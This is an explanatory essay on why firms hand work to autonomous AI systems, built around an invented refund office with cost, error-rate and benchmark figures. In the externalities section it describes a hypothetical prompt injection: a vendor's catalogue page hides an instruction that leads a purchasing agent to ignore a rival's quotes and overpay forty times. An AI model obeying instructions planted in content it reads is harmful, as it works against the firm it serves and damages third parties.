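# Why businesses replace workers with autonomous AI systems, and what high-frequency trading shows

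## The decision a firm makes when it hands work to an AI system

Automation means having a machine do work that a person did before. Early machines mostly moved or shaped things, and later ones ran software that followed fixed rules. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, have extended automation to work such as reading a complaint, comparing suppliers' offers and writing code. Businesses now connect these models to payment systems, databases and e-mail so the software can take actions as well as answer questions. An autonomous AI system is software that makes decisions or takes actions in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each one. A firm considering one has to decide which work to hand over and how much control people keep.

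A firm's decision to hand work to an AI system depends on more than whether the system can do it. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, point out that two equally able systems may lead to different decisions if one costs more to set up, fails more often or carries more legal risk. They use a mathematical model to find the division of work that costs an organisation least, counting risk as a cost. They acknowledge that this describes what a cost-minimising firm should do. Real managers may do something else, such as copy a competitor or please investors, but the calculation is still the right place to start.

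A hypothetical online retailer employs clerks to decide customers' refund claims. A clerk reads the claim, compares it with the order and the returns policy, decides, and then either pays the refund or writes a refusal.

### Jobs and tasks

Reading the claim is a task, a unit of work that the firm can give to a person or a machine. The clerk's job is a bundle of such tasks. Estimates of automation vary widely depending on whether researchers count tasks or jobs. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reviews these estimates.

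When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks inside each occupation, the estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Researchers later estimated that 80% of US workers are in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed to language models such as GPT-4. Both findings can be true, since a job with a tenth of its tasks exposed is still mostly the same job. Both predate the systems firms can buy now, so neither works as a forecast.

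The next distinction is between assisting a worker and replacing one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, draw the line at verification. A person may do a task alone. In an augmented task the AI produces something and a person verifies it. In an automated task the output goes straight on to the next stage and nobody looks at it. (They call these units "steps" and keep "task" for a block of them.)

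Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose the AI does the middle three tasks and the data scientist reads only the draft report. Finding the data and building the analysis are then automated, while drafting is only augmented. Checking the report takes about the same effort whether the AI did one of those tasks or all three, though each added task lowers the chance that the whole sequence comes out right. Handing a task in the middle back to a person breaks the sequence and means another check or more manual work. A firm may therefore give the AI a task that a person would do better, because the AI already does the tasks on either side of it.

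Some evidence supports this. Demirer and colleagues studied business processes that practitioners had documented and found AI-executed steps next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Because this might only mean that neighbouring steps are similar, they also compared similar steps in different workflows, and AI was more likely to carry out a step where it also carried out the neighbouring ones. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since part of the work relies on task sequences that a language model generated and none of it is an experiment.

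After handing tasks to an AI system, a firm still has to decide whether to replace workers. If the system takes over half of each refund clerk's work, the retailer still has all its clerks, now with free hours. It can have them clear the backlog, give them other work, or redraw the jobs so that fewer people cover what remains. Demirer and colleagues treat redrawing jobs as a long-run choice and decline to predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. The delay between adopting AI and redrawing jobs is also a reason for caution about the layoffs that firms now attribute to AI, which may come well after the software is adopted or even before.

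### Tools and systems that act

A spreadsheet does the calculations, but a person decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh describe the shift to AI agents as a move from delegating action to delegating discretion, meaning the judgement about how to go about a task. A program that prints a refusal letter when the clerk presses a button performs an action, while a system told to settle the night's claims within the returns policy also has to choose what evidence to request and decide when it has enough.

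The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes a system's autonomy from the range of actions it is permitted to take. That range depends on whether the system's tools let it only read a database or also change it, and whether they let it reach anything outside the company. Autonomy depends on the system's instructions and on how much people are involved. A system that can search past orders however it chooses but cannot change them can do little direct damage, while one that follows a detailed procedure line by line can do a lot if the procedure ends in a bank transfer.

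In this setting, a firm's system counts as autonomous if nobody approves its individual actions. This is a much weaker requirement than "full autonomy", which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reserves for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control. The survey reports that no such agents are in operation. An autonomous system doesn't need a language model. Even a narrow trading program that compares two prices and sends an order by a fixed rule qualifies.

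### How much a person still does

Engineers have for decades graded how much a human is involved in running a machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Newer scales have four or five levels, but three arrangements cover most of what a business does when it hands work to an AI system.

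With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the AI system's decisions before it takes effect. In an accounts department, for example, the system matches invoices to deliveries and prepares the payments, but an employee must approve each payment before any money leaves the bank.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, an online shop's software might change prices all day while a manager monitors the changes and can freeze them.

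In the loosest arrangement, people set only the goal and the limits, then review the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer whose purchasing system reorders supplies whenever stock runs low, spending up to 50,000 rupees per order, with a monthly review.

An AI system that only advises can become the real decision-maker, even when the organisation chart shows a person in charge. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, illustrates this with a case from Durham, in north-east England, where police officers kept the final decision on suspects but frequently followed a risk-scoring program's advice. European data protection law treats such cases similarly. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*,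 from the Spanish data protection authority, cites guidance under which a person who routinely applies the system's output, without any actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

Firms can also mix the arrangements. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user is an "approver" at the second-highest of five levels. The system works alone and asks the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent for a consequential action. The refund office could require a clerk's approval for large claims and let the system pay small ones under supervision. EDPS (2026) likewise recommends stricter oversight where the risk to people is higher.

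### What the firm is trying to minimise

The firm then asks which arrangement will cost it least in total, given what its rivals do. The total includes labour or running costs and the costs of mistakes, checking and delay.

For the refund office, labour cost is what the retailer spends on clerks, and running cost is what it pays for an AI system's computation, including failed attempts. Mistakes include paying a fraudulent claim and refusing an honest one. Checking takes the time of whoever reviews the decisions. Delay loses sales when customers tire of waiting and shop elsewhere. Rivals can change these amounts even when nothing in the office changes. Once a competitor refunds within a minute, a three-day wait loses the retailer more customers than it did before.

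A firm cannot reduce errors, time and wages all at once, because checking every claim catches errors but takes paid time. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Removing the reviewer saves wages but leaves more errors uncorrected.

The firm also knows some amounts better than others. Its accounts show wages and computing bills, but usually not the harm from unreviewed mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula that weighs the cost of review against expected harm, but they admit that nobody has estimated its parameters. A firm can easily be tempted to compare the wage bill with the computing bill, because it has those numbers, and to treat everything else as small.

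### Costs that fall on other people

Even a firm that measured every item in its calculation correctly would leave out some of the harms and benefits its choice has for others, which economists call externalities. Suppose the refund office wrongly refuses an honest customer, who spends an evening arguing with it. If she stops buying from the retailer, the retailer loses sales and has a reason to care. But her lost evening itself costs the retailer nothing, so the retailer leaves it out.

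The purchasing system shows how large such costs can become. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine that one vendor hides an instruction in its catalogue page for any software that reads it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The system follows the instruction and buys at a fifth above the market price forty times before the monthly review. Because each order is capped at 50,000 rupees, the manufacturer overpays by at most about 330,000 rupees. Darapaneni and colleagues list this loss among the harms to outsiders, which seems wrong, since the manufacturer chose to delegate. The loss is the manufacturer's own and belongs under the cost of mistakes. The externality is the rival vendor's loss of up to forty sales. A clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order, but the software repeats the error until somebody stops it.

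Whether a cost is an externality depends partly on the law. If the rival could sue the manufacturer and win, the rival's lost sales would become part of the manufacturer's cost of mistakes, giving the manufacturer a reason to review orders more than once a month. Externalities can also be benefits. A company that publishes an account of how its system failed helps others avoid the same failure, but generally earns nothing for it.

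### Why trading is the main case

Financial markets began handing decisions to autonomous software much earlier than offices, which have only recently started. In high-frequency trading, programs place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, and firms have competed to cut the delay further. Exchanges record the precise time of each order, so researchers can reconstruct who acted first and how much that was worth. Regulators have also investigated failures of automated markets, such as the one in US share trading on 6 May 2010, and published their findings.

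The owner of a trading program learns quickly whether a trade made money, but a retailer may never find out that a refund was wrongly refused. The refund clerk also has to work from a customer's account of what went wrong, rather than from prices and quantities. Evidence from trading is therefore strongest on speed and rivalry, and weaker on work where nobody can easily tell a good decision from a bad one.

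## Comparing the cost of a worker and of an AI system

The refund office's managers already have the wage bill and an AI supplier's price list, but these aren't enough to compare the costs. Wages are only part of what an employee costs, and the supplier's price covers only the computation.

### What a clerk costs

The comparison should use a worker's full labour cost, which is wages plus taxes, benefits, management, hiring and office costs. All figures in the refund office example are invented. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour, the retailer pays $2 in employer's taxes, and the other items come to $8 an hour. An hour of the clerk's work then costs $30, so a claim that takes ten minutes costs $5. A manager who counted only the wage would put the cost at $3.33 and underestimate what automation could save.

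The retailer saves the full $5 only if every part of that cost goes away. If the office loses a fifth of its clerks, their wages stop, but the rent and the manager's salary probably stay the same. If the retailer keeps all its clerks, it saves nothing at first and gains only the value of the other work they do with the freed time. So $5 is a reasonable figure for a firm that can shrink the whole office, or for a growing firm that would otherwise hire, but it is too high for a firm estimating next month's savings.

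### What the system costs

The running cost includes failed attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attempt at a claim costs 32 cents and 80% of attempts succeed. The rest stall, perhaps because the order database doesn't respond, and the system starts again. It needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts per claim on average, so the running cost is 40 cents per claim. In general, if an attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, a finished task costs *a*/*p* on average.

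That formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. If the customer's photograph is unreadable, every attempt will fail, and the retailer pays for the wasted computation and then for a clerk. The formula also covers only failures that the software can detect. If the system finishes a claim but decides it wrongly, that is a mistake, and its cost is separate.

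Before the system can handle claims, somebody has to connect the model to the order records and the payment system, write the returns policy in a form the software can follow, and test the result on old claims. Suppose this set-up costs $180,000 and lasts three years, or $60,000 a year. Upkeep costs another $60,000 a year, because the policy changes, connections break and the supplier updates its model. If the office handles 200,000 claims a year, set-up and upkeep add 60 cents to each one, which brings the system's cost to $1 a claim, compared with $5 for the clerk. On these invented figures, the retailer saves $4 a claim, or $800,000 a year.

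Some tasks are harder to integrate than others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) includes this in a model of firms that choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves *s*, the gap between the wage and the AI's cost. The extra cost of integrating one more task is *k* times the share already automated, so it rises steadily from zero. If the firm ignores any effect of automation on its sales, it should stop automating when this cost equals *s*, at a share of *s*/*k*.

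With a saving of $4 and an invented *k* of $5, the retailer would automate 80% of claims and save an average of $1.60 across all claims. If it automated every claim, the average would fall to $1.50, because each claim in the last fifth costs more than $4 to integrate. The steady rise in integration cost is a standard simplification that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas adopt, and they don't estimate it from data. Still, it gives a reason to expect offices to automate most of a job and leave the tasks that are most expensive to integrate to people, even when the AI could do all of it.

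The retailer also depends on its supplier, which can raise prices, suffer an outage or withdraw the model. Clerks can resign too, but rarely all at once. If the supplier withdraws the model after one year and the retailer has to repeat the whole set-up, the $180,000 covers one year's claims instead of three, and the cost per claim rises from $1 to $1.60. The retailer would still save money in this invented case, but a firm with a thinner margin might not.

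### Why large volumes favour the machine

Hiring and training a second clerk costs about as much as hiring and training the first. A second copy of the software needs no new training and costs only the computation it uses. If somebody improves the instructions, every copy improves at once. (A bad instruction spreads the same way.)

Software can also run through the night without a second shift, and its capacity is easier to adjust when demand is uneven. A retailer that gets three times as many refund claims in January as in June must either employ enough clerks for January and pay some of them to wait in June, or let the January queue grow. With an AI system, it can buy more computation in January and less in June. This advantage is on top of the $4, because the $5 figure assumes that clerks always have a claim to work on.

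Set-up costs pull in the opposite direction for small firms. Here are the same invented costs for two offices, one with a tenth of the other's claims:

| Cost per claim (invented) | 200,000 claims a year | 20,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Set-up and upkeep | $0.60 | $6.00 |
| AI system, total | $1.00 | $6.40 |
| Clerk | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Saving from automation | $4.00 | −$1.40 |

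The small office would lose money with the same technology. The system breaks even at about 26,000 claims a year, when the $4.60 difference per claim between the cost of a clerk and the system's running cost covers the $120,000 of set-up and upkeep. A small retailer could avoid this loss by buying a ready-made refund system from a company that spreads the set-up cost over many customers. The retailer would then depend on that company as well as on the company that makes the model.

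### The price of a token and the price of a task

Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of listed prices, reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The median is a poor guide to any one buyer's bill, because prices ranged from one cent to $150 per million tokens and the models on sale changed between 2023 and 2026.

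A better comparison holds quality fixed. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated each model's capability from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Zhu found that the listed price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, and of choosing which benchmarks to trust, gave estimates from about 29% to 59% a year. In two of Zhu's six versions of the analysis, the results were consistent with no fall at all.

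Zhu found that the fall in prices came mostly from new models that could do more for a similar price. Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper each year, so a retailer that keeps the same model gets very little of the headline fall. To get the rest, it has to switch to new models and test them. The fall has also been uneven, and Zhu found none from January to July 2026. These are list prices, and large customers may have negotiated undisclosed discounts.

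A firm pays for finished work, though, and that can become more expensive even as the price per token falls, because newer models often use more tokens. Many of them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level among the models that offered the best value. Among all models, it fell almost half as fast. Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year.

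Both trends can hold at once. A firm can buy the same level of performance for less next year, but if it always wants the best model available, it pays for larger models and longer reasoning.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a still steeper fall, with the cost of a given benchmark score dropping to a thirteenth each year. In their most striking example, a score of 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025, and within 18 months a newer model matched it for four hundredths of a cent. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by 32% a quarter two years later. If older models can easily handle refund claims, the slower rate is the better guide for the retailer. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same science test, where the lowest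 cost of achieving a low score fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result claimed in an earlier version of the paper. This is weaker evidence against Roodman and Bye than it may look, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the dataset behind the thirteenfold figure. The evidence for a steep fall is therefore fairly good for benchmark questions, but none of these studies measured the price of office work. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

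The dispute doesn't matter much for the refund office, because running cost is only 40 cents of the invented $1. If it fell by 90%, to 4 cents, the system would cost 64 cents and the saving would rise from $4 to $4.36. Most of the remaining cost is people's time spent on set-up and upkeep, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do.

The same arithmetic helps a firm decide whether to wait for lower prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the concern that fast-falling prices give customers little reason to adopt a service now or to stay with one supplier. The point about staying with one supplier seems right, at least where switching is easy. But the refund office would give up $800,000 in savings by waiting a year, and its entire computing bill is only $80,000, so it shouldn't wait for cheaper tokens. Waiting makes sense for a firm whose system uses a great deal of computation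 per task.

### A hundred times cheaper than an expert

The best-known direct comparison between the cost of a model and of a person comes from OpenAI, which sells AI models. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

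In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI reported that the models were "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than the experts. It noted that these figures count only the model's computing time and the bill for it, and exclude overseeing the model, asking it to try again and fitting its output into a workplace. The comparison also understates the cost of the experts, because Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task at the median hourly wage for the occupation, which is less than the full labour cost. They had no cost estimates for the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, so there is no cost figure for the best performer in the test.

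The missing items can shrink the ratio drastically. Suppose an expert asks the model for one attempt, reads it, and does the whole task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. Let the expert's own work cost *H*, the attempt *a* and the reading *r*, and let *p* be the chance that the attempt is usable. The expected cost is

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

If an attempt costs a hundredth of *H* and half of all attempts are usable, the total is 51% of *H* plus the cost of reading, so even a model this cheap cuts the cost of the task by less than half. The arrangement saves money whenever *a* + *r* is less than *pH*. With a very cheap model, the saving therefore depends almost entirely on how often the model succeeds and how long a person needs to tell whether it has.

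Patwardhan and colleagues analysed several arrangements of this kind, including one where the expert asks for several attempts before giving up, and still found potential savings in time and money. That seems plausible, but the savings are much smaller than a hundredfold, and cheaper computation won't increase them much. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating work to keep falling, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall.

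A similar gap appears on longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at tasks long enough that a model completes only half of them, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. It put the model's cost at roughly 3% of the person's, and argued that computing bills have risen because models now finish longer tasks. If so, cost isn't what limits automation. But the 3% may be too low, since the tasks on which models succeed may be the cheaper ones. Half the attempts also fail, and if a person has to redo those, the saving drops from 97% to about half, before counting the cost of checking the rest.

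GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each came with its full context in the instructions, and the model had one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on company software, personal data or talking to people. A refund clerk's job involves all three, because the clerk looks up a named customer's order in the company's own system and may have to ask the customer what happened. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that high scores on such tasks would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession. The study's success rates are old, since even its newest models date from 2025, but the costs left out of its cost figure have not fallen.

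If the hundredfold figure applied to refund claims, handling a claim would cost 5 cents instead of $5. In the invented example it costs $1, twenty times as much, and most of that difference comes from set-up and upkeep.

### When a saving adds little output

At $1 a claim, the system does the same work for a fifth of the cost. The retailer may cut its prices, sell more and hire people for other work. But it would have a reason to automate even if the system were barely cheaper than the clerk. Suppose the system costs $4.80 a claim. The retailer saves 20 cents a claim, or $40,000 a year, and replaces about 33,000 hours of clerical work. The clerks lose as much work as they would if the system cost $1 a claim, but the economy gains only one-twentieth as much.

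The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers without much gain in productivity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that so-so automation can be a problem even for a firm with no competitors. Automating refund decisions might be an example if the system needs a lot of upkeep.

Taxes can make an AI system cheaper for a business than a worker, even when the system uses up more in labour and computing. About 33 cents of the clerk's $5 is the employer's tax. Without it, the clerk's work costs $4.67, which is 13 cents less than the $4.80 system. The retailer still saves 20 cents by switching, because it pays the tax on clerks and no such tax on software.

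Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the US taxed labour more heavily than equipment and software, and so encouraged too much automation. The law has since moved further in that direction. US firms have always been able to deduct wages from their taxable profit in the year they pay them. In 2025 Congress made a similar immediate deduction permanent for most new equipment, while payroll taxes still apply only to people. If a retailer rents its AI system by the token, the data centre's owner gets the equipment deduction, and the retailer benefits only if competition leads suppliers to lower their prices.

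Pay above the market rate similarly encourages businesses to automate. Suppose the clerk's $30 an hour is $6 more than the same person could get elsewhere, perhaps because of a union agreement. Economists call the extra $6 a rent, and it comes to $1 a claim. Ignoring taxes, if the system still costs $4.80 a claim, the retailer gains 20 cents a claim by automating, while the clerk moves to another job and loses $1. Together they are 80 cents worse off, because the system uses $4.80 of computing and upkeep to replace work worth $4 elsewhere. An identical office that paid the market rate would have kept its clerks, since they would cost $4 a claim.

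Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms may therefore tend to automate well-paid tasks, which eliminates the workers' rent (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) without raising output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as another way that a single firm can automate too much. The size of the effect depends on how much of a worker's pay is rent. A high wage may instead reflect skills that other employers would also pay for, in which case the firm's saving is real.

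Labour disputes give managers another reason to prefer software. A strike or a public row about working conditions costs money, and a firm that expects one should count it as part of the cost of employing people. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI automation rather than in information technology generally. One would expect this if some firms buy AI partly to reduce labour disputes. Such a firm might accept a system that appears to cost slightly more than its clerks, because that comparison leaves out the cost of a strike.

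## Comparing the mistakes people and AI systems make

The refund office's $4 saving assumes that the clerk and the AI system decide claims equally well. If they don't, the retailer should add an expected loss to the cost of each decision. With a cost per decision *c*, an error rate *e* and an average loss per error *L*, the total is

*c* + *eL*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clerk gets 2% of claims wrong and the system gets 4% wrong. If each error loses *L* dollars, the average claim costs $5 + 0.02*L* with the clerk and $1 + 0.04*L* with the system. The system's extra errors cancel out its $4 saving when *L* is $4/0.02 = $200. In general, the break-even loss per error is the difference in cost before errors divided by the difference in error rates.

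| Average loss per error (invented) | Clerk, total per claim | AI system, total per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $6 | $3 |
| $200 | $9 | $9 |
| $300 | $11 | $13 |

If a mistake costs the retailer less than $200, automating is more profitable even though the AI system is less accurate. Most mistakes on an online shop's refund claims probably cost the shop less than that. At $50 an error, the retailer saves $600,000 a year by automating but makes 8,000 wrong decisions instead of 4,000.

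Managers often say they automate to reduce errors, and some do. But a firm's purchase of an AI system is not evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. To support that claim, the firm would have to publish the error rates of both the system and the staff.

Accuracy can be the real reason for replacing workers when errors are expensive. The small office with 20,000 claims a year would pay $6.40 a claim for the system, $1.40 more than for a clerk. If the system got only 1% of claims wrong, it would still be worth buying when each error cost more than $140.

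The retailer counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose an error does $250 of harm, $100 of it to customers. The retailer counts the other $150, which makes the cost per claim $7 with the system and $8 with the clerk, so it automates. If it counted the full $250, the clerk would be cheaper, at $10 per claim compared with $11 for the system.

A single error rate also combines mistakes with very different costs. Suppose the retailer loses $40 when it pays a fraudulent claim and $150 in future sales when it refuses an honest customer. A clerk who makes each mistake on 1% of claims makes errors that cost an average of $1.90 per claim. A system that wrongly pays 3.5% of claims and wrongly refuses 0.5% makes twice as many mistakes, but they cost only $2.15 per claim. A retailer can often choose this mix by telling the system to pay when in doubt.

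### Where automated judgement did better

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6–16%. In many of the studies, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the person.

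Inconsistency probably explains part of the gap. The economist Mullainathan notes that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. A language model, unlike a formula, can give different answers to the same question.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested the idea on bail. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and is supposed to base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. The researchers trained a program on records from New York City, where judges made this decision in more than 750,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. The main outcome was whether a released defendant failed to appear in court. In their simulation, following the program's ranking of risk could have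 cut these failures by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by 42% without more failures. They found similar results in national data. They also trained a program to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were informative.

This was a simulation, and no judge used the program. Judges may also care about things the program didn't predict, such as violent crime, so some of their apparent mistakes may reflect a different aim.

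In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied real hiring decisions at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overrode its ratings more often made hires who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been using knowledge that the test lacked, their hires should have stayed longer. However, the firms didn't assign managers to override at random, and a worker who stays longer isn't necessarily a better worker.

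In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. These are relative increases among all applicants, so the 17% increase partly reflects the larger number of job offers.

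Human recruiters, not the AI, decided whom to hire, after reading or listening to every interview and considering a standardised test score. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information, which seems right. For the refund office, the experiment supports having software question the customer but doesn't show whether software should settle the claim.

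The AI interviews shifted some work to the review stage. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, and that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers only one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

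The bail program and the hiring test were also narrow tools, built to predict one outcome from thousands of past cases. Their success suggests that software can beat people at repeated predictions with a clear result. It is much weaker evidence that an AI agent can beat people at reading an unfamiliar complaint, searching three databases and then issuing a payment.

### Cases that people have already decided

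The bail study had to deal with missing outcomes, because researchers could see whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge had released him. Almost any comparison using a firm's own records has the same problem. Employers, for example, see only how the people they hired turned out.

The refund office has the same gap. The retailer may later discover that a claim it paid was fraudulent, perhaps because the returned box contains a brick, but it usually never finds out whether a customer it refused was honest. Suppose the clerks can hear over the telephone when a caller is making up a story. The claims they paid are then less likely to be fraudulent than the written records suggest, and the ones they refused are more likely to be. A system that learned only from paid claims would therefore underestimate the risk of fraud in new claims, and a test on paid claims wouldn't reveal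 the error.

Scoring the system by how often it agrees with past decisions doesn't solve this either. Each time the system corrects a clerk's mistake, the correction counts as an error, so the system can get full marks only by copying the clerks' mistakes.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round the missing outcomes by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. In the refund office the method would work like this, with invented numbers:

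1. A lenient clerk and a strict clerk each receive 10,000 claims at random. The lenient clerk refuses 500 and the strict one 1,000.
2. The AI system ranks the lenient clerk's 9,500 paid claims by risk and picks out the 500 riskiest for refusal, which brings the refusals to 1,000.
3. The retailer counts the frauds among the 9,000 claims still paid and compares them with the frauds among the strict clerk's 9,000.

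If the first group contains 60 frauds and the second 90, the system chose its extra refusals better than the strict clerk did. Somebody paid every claim in the comparison, so every outcome is known. The number of refusals has to match because anyone can reduce fraud by refusing more people. But the method can only test the system as an addition to a lenient clerk, so it can't show what would happen if the system paid claims that every clerk refuses.

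A retailer can find those directly by paying a small random sample of the claims it would normally refuse, then investigating them. It would lose some money to fraud, but a shop can afford that when claims are $40 each. A court couldn't release defendants at random to collect data.

### How reliable AI agents are on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures reliability by the length of a task. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, of the form

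*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The length *h*, at which the model succeeds half the time, is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both count human time. A model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish such a task in minutes, but half of its attempts fail.

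In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. It later lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. A refund office needs a success rate much higher than 80%. On the curve through the February figures, the model would match the clerk's hypothetical 98% success rate only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

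That last number is an extrapolation, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust it. METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, shortening a half-hour task to ten minutes may not make an agent much more reliable.

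The long horizons also have a weakness, because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less and few were at the lengths where the newest models begin to fail, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but remained weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

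Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that the whole measure overstates what AI does in practice because tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good argument against using the chart to forecast what a business can automate. It is weaker as a general verdict, because OpenAI's research, unlike refund claims, is among the hardest work anyone gives these models.

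### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that somebody paid for, rather than on tidy tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It has 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

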